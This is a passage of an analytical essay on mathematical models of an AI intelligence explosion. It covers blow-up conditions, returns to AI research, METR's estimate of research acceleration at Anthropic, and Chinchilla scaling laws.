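So $A^{-\varepsilon}$ falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a definite time $T^*$. At that moment $A$ is infinite. If $A_0$ is the starting capability and $g_0 = kA_0^{\varepsilon}$ is the starting growth rate (as a proportion of $A$ per year), then $T^* = 1/(\varepsilon g_0)$, and the growth rate at time $t$ is

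$$g(t) = kA^{\varepsilon} = \frac{g_0}{1 - t/T^*}$$

The growth rate has doubled halfway to $T^*$, is tenfold when 90% of the time has passed, and is a hundredfold at 99%. This holds for every positive $\varepsilon$. What $\varepsilon$ changes is the length of the wait and how much capability grows in the meantime. Here are some cases in which $A$ starts out doubling every two years:

| $p$ | Time to blow-up | Growth in $A$ by 90% of that time |
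|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 years | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 5.8 years | 100-fold |
| 1.1 | 29 years | 10 billion-fold |
| 1.01 | 289 years | $10^{100}$-fold |

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through the same family of curves in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), and was surprised to find that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. As the exponent $p$ falls towards 1, the singularity moves further into the future, and it disappears only when $p$ is exactly 1. A small error in estimating $p$ can therefore move the date by decades, or remove it.

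Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that if capability grows at least as fast as the equation gives for $p$ above 1, it must reach infinity no later than the same date, $T^*$. If $p$ is 1 or less and the multiplier in front stays bounded, capability does not reach infinity in finite time.

Why would $p$ be above 1 for AI? Recent models mostly borrow from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 made the growth of technology depend on the number of researchers $L$:

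$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the productivity of a researcher, $\lambda$ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and $\beta$ is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, this growth is slower than exponential. But suppose AI does the research on a fixed stock of computing power $C$, and $A$ measures how efficiently the software uses it. Then the research labour is $L = CA$, and substituting gives $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. This is above 1 whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, which is the same as saying that the returns to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$, are above 1. The value of $r$ can only be estimated from data.

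### Solomonoff's eleven years

People had been getting blow-ups out of this kind of feedback long before the economists did. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff used two equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, lets $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with $c = 1$ at the start. Money buys artificial members at the rate $dc/dt = Rx$, where $R$ is spending and $x$ is computing power per dollar. And $x$ grows at a rate proportional to $c$, so a community twice as large halves the time that computing power per dollar takes to double, from four years to two. Combining them gives

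$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{a(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R, \qquad a = \frac{\ln 2}{4}$$

For large $c$ the squared term dominates, and the equation behaves like the case $p = 2$. If $R = 1$, which means spending enough to match the whole human community in one year at starting prices, $c$ becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. A budget one hundredth the size makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing gets cheaper while the machines it buys accumulate.

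Solomonoff favoured the 11-year case. From guesses about hardware prices, he put the starting point forty years ahead, around 2025. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought a hundredfold increase in those 11 years very likely. In his view, the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Until then it had done so only because engineers kept replacing the underlying technology, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits.

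The philosopher Toby Ord, of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, has a simpler version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose AI supplies all the labour behind Moore's Law. Every doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of the digital researchers, who finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first takes two years, the total is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

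After $n$ doublings, $4(1 - 1/2^n)$ years have passed. The sum is correct, but it requires the eleventh doubling to take 17 hours and the twentieth to take two minutes, including the time to manufacture and install the chips.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) gets the same behaviour from knowledge instead of money. Its first model assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that speed is $V = e^W$ when the stock of knowledge is $W$. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, progress is exponential. If computers add it in proportion to their speed, there is a singularity. Moravec concedes that $V = e^W$ is surely too optimistic, since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, and tries $V = W^2$, which still produces a singularity. Progress slows to an exponential only when $V = W$.

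In *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hanson (1999) quotes the programmer Hal Finney's objection that knowledge is unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns will diminish and coordinating so many machines will waste effort. The strength of this objection depends on the version of the model. Suppose knowledge $W$ grows at a rate equal to only the square root of computing power $V$. If $V = W^2$, then $dW/dt = W$, so growth is exponential and never reaches infinity in finite time. If $V = e^W$, then $dW/dt = e^{W/2}$, and knowledge still reaches infinity in finite time.

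### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

With a power of $A$ on the right-hand side, any growth that overtakes every exponential also reaches infinity by some date. Ord shows that this is a quirk of the formula. Take a general rule $dA/dt = f(A)$. Gaining a small amount $dA$ takes a time $dA/f(A)$, so the time needed to climb from $A_0$ all the way to infinity is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

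If this integral is finite and $f(A)$ stays positive throughout, there is a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Jafari and colleagues call it the Osgood criterion, and they propose preventing a singularity by capping power or throttling computation so that the integral stays infinite.

If $f(A) = A\log A$, the growth rate is $\log A$, which rises forever, so $A$ eventually overtakes any exponential. Substituting $u = \log A$ turns the equation into $du/dt = u$, so $u$ grows exponentially and $A$ grows doubly exponentially. Both stay finite at every date, so there is no singularity. If $f(A) = A(\log A)^2$, the equation for $u$ becomes $du/dt = u^2$, which is the case $p = 2$ again, and $A$ reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec had found nearly the same pair of examples in 2003. Extending the first example to $A\log A\,\log\log A$ and so on gives faster growth each time,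 but $A$ still stays finite at every date.

In continuous models, this gap is narrow. Ord gives an example that would fall within it. If $A$ AI researchers each contribute in proportion to $\log A$, because they learn a little from one another, then total progress is proportional to $A\log A$. Kurzweil had argued for the same form in an exchange with Vinge and Moravec, on the grounds that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size. He therefore thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. Ord admits that growth could easily fall outside the gap if researchers duplicate work or ideas get harder to find.

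A rising growth rate in the data is not enough to show that a singularity is coming, though many people would read it that way. Suppose a capability measure $A$ grew at a rate of 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%, and the rate kept climbing by ten points a month. $A$ would grow as $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is finite at every date. A singularity of the $kA^p$ kind needs the growth rate to rise along the curve $g_0/(1 - t/T^*)$, which is hard to tell from a straight line early on.

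Jafari and colleagues are more hopeful about testing for a runaway. They propose tracking how fast improvement speeds up as capability rises, in effect estimating $p$ from logged data, and using the result to certify a system as safe or raise the alarm. Ord objects that the blow-up condition depends on $f(A)$ at every level up to infinity, while the data cover only a short range. Returns that are weak now could become strong later, or the reverse. He still counts an estimate above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against, which seems about right. But certifying a system as safe would require a guarantee that the relation measured today will hold at levels no system has reached.

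### Why a loop needs time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain used immediately. Real AI research goes in rounds. Someone has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one, and the time this takes is the generation time.

Growth can reach infinity in finite time if gains arrive continuously, but not if they arrive at fixed intervals. For example, if $dA/dt = A^2$ and $A$ starts at 1, with time in years, $A$ becomes infinite after one year. If the same gain instead arrives once a year, so that $A_{n+1} = A_n + A_n^2$, $A$ is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is still faster than any exponential, but it has no singularity. No other choice of gain would produce one, because there are only finitely many rounds before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds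 speed up but never get shorter than some minimum.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Let $T_n$ be the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the gain from it. Ord's singularity theorem is that $A$ blows up if and only if

$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose Achilles has to cover infinitely many shrinking distances to catch a tortoise, and the second the boundlessness condition. Solomonoff's series in Ord's version meets both, since the rounds add up to four years and the speed keeps doubling. A singularity requires each condition, however strongly the other is met. If round $n$ takes $1/n$ years, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. There is a singularity if round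 $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years, even if it adds only $1/n$ to $A$.

Whether growth has a singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In the second example, the blow-up comes after about 100.6 years. Ten years before it, the loop has gone round $10^{100}$ times and added a total of only about 231. The first example has no singularity, yet it would be beyond anyone's control within a few rounds.

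Generation time is different from doubling time, which depends on both the length of the round and the size of the gain. If each round takes a year and the gains keep growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without leading to a singularity.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, finding a better way of training a model takes months, and an agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of gains if nothing else changes. On this view, a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential for a while but does not reach infinity in finite time.

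His argument about infinity is convincing, but growth could still become very fast. A continuous equation is a fair approximation as long as doubling takes much longer than one round. If no round in the Moore's Law example can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take nearly four years, as before. After that, $A$ doubles every month, which is exponential growth by a factor of 4,096 a year.

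### The choice of measure

So far $A$ has been "some measure of capability". Thorstad requires any singularity hypothesis to name the quantity before making any claim about how it grows. This matters because the quantity determines what kind of explosion the equations describe. Jones's model with AI researchers tracks the efficiency of software, so it describes an explosion of research labour, which might or might not come with more intelligent systems.

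The scale also matters, as Walsh pointed out, and researchers often choose one without discussing it. A chess program that gains 40 points a year improves linearly on the logarithmic Elo scale, but its playing strength compounds at about 26% a year.

Whether there is a singularity depends much less on the scale. If playing strength passed every finite value by some date, its logarithm would too, by the same date. Ord calls two measures similar when neither can grow without bound unless the other does, so if one has a singularity, the other does too. This isn't true of measures that aren't similar, such as the two in Chalmers's discussion, where the score $I$ can grow without bound while the rescaled $1 - 1/I$ stays below 1.

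Physicists face the same issue with black holes. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description, a quantity becomes infinite at the event horizon, though the curvature there is finite. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, produced by the way Schwarzschild had labelled points in space and time. The singularity at the centre is essential, meaning that no relabelling removes it.

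Ord's example of a coordinate singularity in AI is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system does one task an hour and gets 10% of them wrong, and its makers cut the error rate by one percentage point a year. The mean time between failures starts at 10 hours. It reaches 20 hours after five years, 50 after eight and 100 after nine, then goes to infinity at the end of the tenth year. This is exactly the curve for $p = 2$, yet the error rate falls steadily, with no feedback loop or acceleration. Measured as reliability, the same progress is a steady rise from 90% to the maximum of 100%.

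So a measure can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord applies this point to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in METR's test, but the system might still learn slowly or lack originality. Because the horizon measures task length, a longer one also need not shorten the rounds of AI research.

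Jafari and colleagues measure capability by how far a system's error on a set of benchmarks has fallen towards a minimum that no system can beat. This measure reaches its maximum when the error equals that minimum, so it can't go to infinity. Their definition of a singularity also covers an infinite rate of change at a finite level, but their main theorem is about capability itself becoming infinite. They also claim that the estimated exponent doesn't depend on how one scales the individual errors, but in general it does. For example, a quantity growing exponentially has $p = 1$, while its logarithm grows linearly and has $p = 0$.

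### How modellers read the infinity

Hardly anyone who uses these equations expects intelligence to become infinite. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists infinite progress as one of nine meanings of the term and notes that few, if any, find it plausible. Solomonoff took the infinity in his model as a sign that the equations were breaking down, as physicists do with the infinity in a black hole. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity.

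Some economists rule such models out from the start. Sandberg describes a paper that requires that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never have started from zero at a finite date in the past. With $dA/dt = kA^p$, the first requirement excludes every $p$ above 1 and the second every $p$ below 1, so only exponential growth is left. Sandberg replies that a simplified model should not be required to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, but it is still very useful away from them. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present.

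World population is a good test of this view, because for a long time it followed a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Michael Kremer's 1993 model attributes this to a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so that population grows at a rate proportional to its square, or $p = 2$. Since about 1970 population has fallen below the curve, as people had fewer children than their technology could feed. The model had still described a real acceleration, and its failure marked a real change in how population grows. But the acceleration may instead have been a series of exponentials. Sandberg reports that Hanson fitted world output over two million years with three successive exponentials, for the hunting, farming and industrial eras, and that a hyperbola fitted worse.

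Even if we know that a hyperbolic model will eventually fail, we don't know how much capability will have grown by then. The model may fit for only a short time and still cover a huge increase, because so much of a hyperbola's rise comes near the end. The hyperbolic growth might end at a limit on intelligence or, much earlier, at a limit on how quickly one round of research can lead to the next.

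Ord ends his paper by warning that faster research could be dangerous even if it doesn't lead to a singularity. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster and never accelerates it again, so that the old path $A(t)$ becomes $A(10t)$. The curve keeps its shape and gains no new singularity, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. Research on safety, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to respond might not speed up nearly as much.

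## Whether AI research can speed itself up enough

If AI systems did all the research on AI software, progress would accelerate only if $r = \lambda/\beta$ were above 1. In Jones's equation, $\lambda$ measures how much additional researchers help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate of the technology:

$$g = \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

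Doubling the research labour $L$ multiplies $g$ by $2^{\lambda}$, which doubles the pace if $\lambda$ is 1 and raises it by about 41% if $\lambda$ is one half. Each doubling of $A$ divides $g$ by $2^{\beta}$, so if $\beta$ is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast every time the technology doubles.

The two effects cancel when $A$ grows $r$ times as fast as $L$, so one doubling of research labour pays for $r$ doublings of the technology. Now let AI do the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If $r$ is 1.5, the extra researchers pay for one and a half further doublings at the old pace, and progress speeds up. If $r$ is 0.5, they pay for only half a doubling, so each doubling takes longer than the last, though in the model progress never quite stops. (In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*,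 Ord uses $r$ for the exponent $1 + \lambda - \beta$ instead. The threshold is 1 either way, but the numbers usually differ.)

### Rising research effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, provides the best-known evidence that ideas do get harder to find. It is the source of the eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while an eighteenfold rise in effort is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of the technology, which makes $r$ about 5, even though people often quote the eighteenfold rise as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

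So ideas can get much harder to find while $r$ stays well above 1. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But to rule out an explosion, they would have to show that $r$ is below 1.

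The chip figure doesn't carry over directly to AI, though, because Bloom's team measured research effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people. A software-only loop adds AI researchers but no chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that $r$ must be lower when labour is the only input that grows.

### Estimates for AI research

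For AI itself, Chan and colleagues rely on *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), in which Ho and Whitfill estimated $r$ from the history of three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published in a subfield as a stand-in for research labour. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9.

The uncertainty is large. The three 90% credible intervals for $r$ run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies wholly above 1. The central estimates are all above 1, which would imply acceleration, but an $r$ of 0.9 also falls within the intervals for two of the three subfields.

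The separate estimates of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are stranger than their ratio. Averaged over the three subfields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01. Jones's theory caps $\lambda$ at 1, whereas a value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Large teams may sometimes achieve things that small ones can't, but a more ordinary explanation is that AI companies were buying far more computing power while they hired more researchers. An estimate that leaves out computing power will attribute its effects to the researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias estimates of $r$ upward. Counting authors could also inflate $\lambda$ if uncounted researchers in neighbouring fields were contributing more and more.

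The estimates may also err in the other direction. Most ignore improvements that companies make after the main training run, and one brilliant AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. The estimates also measure how efficiently companies train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Nobody knows whether $r$ is similar for training and running models.

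### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these averages to project what would happen after full automation. They assume that research labour is proportional to $A$, so the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda - \beta}$, or $A^{0.39}$. Each doubling of $A$ then multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Reaching ten times the original growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings. The first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. They round up to nine doublings and add up the series:

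$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation starts from the point when AI can do all of the research, so it isn't a forecast for early 2028. It also assumes that $r$ stays constant while software improves several hundredfold, and that neither computing power nor data limits progress. The assumption that labour grows in proportion to $A$ is easy to defend if better software lets a company run more copies of the same AI researcher. Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable" if better software produces more capable researchers instead.

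The answer depends a great deal on the odd value of $\lambda$, as one can see by changing the parameters and keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months:

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r$ | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 44 months |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | never |

The first three rows have the same $r$ but different timings, so $r$ determines whether progress accelerates but not how soon. In the last row, cutting $\lambda$ to its theoretical maximum without changing $\beta$ removes the acceleration. The right correction depends on why the estimate was too high. If the error inflated $\lambda$ and $\beta$ together, the projection is off by only about six months, but if it inflated $\lambda$ alone, the corrected projection has no explosion.

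Another calculation in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work, so OpenAI could match the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies currently employ thousands. Full automation would therefore raise research labour perhaps a thousandfold at once, and with $\lambda$ at 1.40, that would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. The projection instead starts from today's pace. This discrepancy more likely means that the equation doesn't work with so much labour than that the projection is cautious. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year.

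### Experiments, leftover tasks and training runs

AI researchers may have ideas faster than a company can test them, because testing takes chips. Whitfill and Wu studied this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Chan and colleagues' summary of the limited data is that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

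Better software would not let a laboratory run more experiments if those experiments have to keep up with its largest training run. Suppose the laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a year, each a hundredth the size of that run. If its software becomes twice as efficient, each experiment needs half as much computing power. But the largest run now accomplishes twice as much too, so experiments that keep up with it need as much computing power as before. The laboratory can still run only 100 a year, and a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

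It is an open question whether experiments have to keep up. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might improve those predictions. But some ideas prove useful only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with a little. This friction looks the most likely to stop a software loop. A company could learn a lot about it by checking how often the ideas that did best in its small experiments also did best at scale.

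Some tasks may also resist automation. Thorstad's bottleneck formula limits the speed-up to tenfold while people still do a tenth of the work, but that share could fall. The limit is twentyfold at 5% and a hundredfold at 1%. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek find that automation can in principle overcome such bottlenecks if it advances fast enough. Their result covers research on hardware as well as software, so it gives less support to a feedback loop in software alone. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation longest.

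Training runs take time however many researchers there are, and the largest currently take three months or more. In the tenfold projection, the third doubling takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Research can continue during a training run, but the AI researchers doing it get no better until the new model arrives. If a new model arrives once every three months and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the tenfold pace is reached after about 27 months instead of 17. Long training runs would therefore delay the acceleration considerably but not prevent it. Companies can keep improving a model after its main training run, though it is unclear how far that can go.

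A shortage of training data might affect what self-improving AI becomes good at more than whether self-improvement starts. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write a large supply of maths or coding problems, keep the answers that pass a check and train on them. Much AI research can be checked in a similar way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects AI to improve at AI research as suddenly as it improved at mathematics. Feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive, so AI could become superb at AI research long before it is superb at everything.

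### What AI already does in the laboratories

All of those projections start from full automation, which no company has reached. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI does while people supervise only in broad terms, which was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. They also describe an automated pipeline that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference.

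The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is less impressed. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September, he points out that Anthropic's chart shows no cases of AI doing research tasks entirely on its own. He also cites OpenAI's report *Research Acceleration*, in which OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes. By contrast, METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at three hours on METR's own coding tasks.

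Naam admits that the tasks aren't comparable, but his basic point is sound. A working day contains 32 stretches of 15 minutes. If a system had an 80% chance of completing each one correctly and couldn't recover from a mistake, it would get through the day without an error less than once in a thousand tries. Real systems can catch some of their own mistakes, and people can catch others, which is why these systems are already useful. But AI can speed up research without working alone, so how often it succeeds alone is a poor measure of how much it speeds up the company's research.

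### METR's measurement at Anthropic

A more direct measurement appeared in November, after METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

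Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In the statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

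METR worries that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade and might not extend to "messy" ones, according to the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster by comparison. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, offer another explanation for at least some of the recent acceleration across the industry. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up since 2023, apparently because of these models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. But OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, so METR's baseline already includes much of that change.

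Staff surveys are much weaker evidence. Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the effective labour force had grown twelvefold, progress would be 12 times as fast with a $\lambda$ of 1 and 32 times as fast with a $\lambda$ of 1.40, but the measured figure is about two. Either the employees are exaggerating or something other than labour is holding the company back, and probably both. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

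Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it said in its filing for a stock-market listing it "may imminently meet". To meet it, the company must be progressing twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is a fair reading of METR's central estimate, but the lower end of METR's range is well below two, and a slow baseline would make the threshold look easier to reach than it is. Separately, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

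AI research can run at twice its earlier pace without continuing to accelerate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists estimates of the speedup that rose within about six weeks from at least 1.5-fold for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7-fold for Haiku 5.5 and then to METR's 1.9-fold. These estimates do not establish that the speedup is growing, because METR attributes the last increase to a change in the data, which now includes unreleased models.

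### Whether the loop is five to ten times too weak

Naam claims that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. To compare this with METR's later figures, let $k$ be the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. The loop sustains itself when $k$ reaches 1, so a loop 5 to 10 times too weak has a $k$ between 0.1 and 0.2. Each improvement then leads to a total of $1/(1-k)$ improvements, including itself, so feedback that weak would make progress only about 11% to 25% faster.

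METR's central estimate implies a stronger loop. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.44. The loop would need to be only a little more than twice as strong. With the same 80% share, it would need to be about five times as strong at the bottom of METR's range, a speed-up of 1.3, and about 1.6 times as strong at the top, a speed-up of 3. Naam's claim therefore fits only the bottom of the range.

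This comparison may overstate the feedback, because it assumes that the whole speed-up comes from feedback that has already had its full effect. A company that gives its programmers a good assistant gets a one-time jump in pace, even if the faster pace does little to make the next assistant more useful. If most of the doubling is a jump of that kind, $k$ is lower and Naam could still be right. But $k$ could also be higher, if recent models haven't yet had their full effect on the next ones. A few more years of data would distinguish these possibilities, as would a shorter series in which the company reported the pace and AI's share of it for each generation of models.

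The acceleration METR measured also isn't necessarily self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. Chan and colleagues, who cite this work, conclude that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold for this but that newer systems are probably getting close. METR found that compute didn't grow faster than before, but the ordinary growth in compute could still have supported both the old pace and the new one. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the doubled pace would probably fall, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

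## Whether scaling can continue

Scaling means improving AI by using more computation, more data and larger models. People who expect it to stall usually say it has run into diminishing returns, by which they may mean that each extra unit of computing power reduces prediction error by less than the one before, that each reduction in error adds less capability, or that each gain in capability is worth less money. The first claim is certainly true, and has been since companies began training language models. The other two are disputed, and they matter more for whether machine intelligence can keep improving.

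### Error and computing power

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and a scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss a model will reach. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted

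$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible error, which remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible error, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a company with a fixed computing budget must trade model size against the amount of text. Under an influential rule from 2020, a company with ten times the budget should make its model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2-fold. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla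 had a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much training text, and it did better on a wide range of tasks.

If a company divides its computing budget $C$ optimally, the reducible error in the formula is proportional to $C^{-s}$, with $s = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. The original exponents, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$, give $s \approx 0.155$. Ten times the computing power then removes about 30% of the reducible error, since $10^{-0.155} \approx 0.70$.

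The original fit turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The program that produced the original fit had stopped too early, and its result implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The new exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, agree with the ratio of 20 and make the returns slightly better:

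| Increase in computing power | Reducible error left, original fit | Reducible error left, revised fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 70% | 66% |
| 100-fold | 49% | 44% |
| 1,000-fold | 34% | 29% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 12% | 9% |

Halving the reducible error takes about 88 times the computing power on the original fit and 49 times on the revised one. Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that each halving of the error takes a million times as much computing power. That figure matches an exponent of 0.05 and probably comes from the older laws, which had no irreducible term, so the whole loss counted as removable. In either case, a company that wants steady progress has to keep multiplying its inputs.

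Later researchers have mostly refined the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that ambiguities of up to 15% in the original paper's parameter counts hardly affected its main results. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) showed that the formula errs when a model is very large or very small relative to its data, because it treats size and data as independent. Adding one parameter to link them cut the formula's error on one set of much larger runs from about 5% to 0.7%. Since the formula predicts large runs this well, it gives little reason to expect that models' prediction error will soon stop improving with scale.

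### Error and capability

On the revised fit, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. So Chinchilla gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average, and no model could average more than about 16% on the same text. Ten times the computing power would raise the average only to a little under 15%, but small changes in prediction can produce large changes in what a model can do.

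Suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that fails at 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At a failure rate of 0.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. If each new model halved the failure rate, the length of task it could manage would double every time, even though each reduction in the failure rate would be smaller than the last. Returns that diminish on one measure can therefore hold steady on another, although failure per step isn't the same thing as prediction loss.

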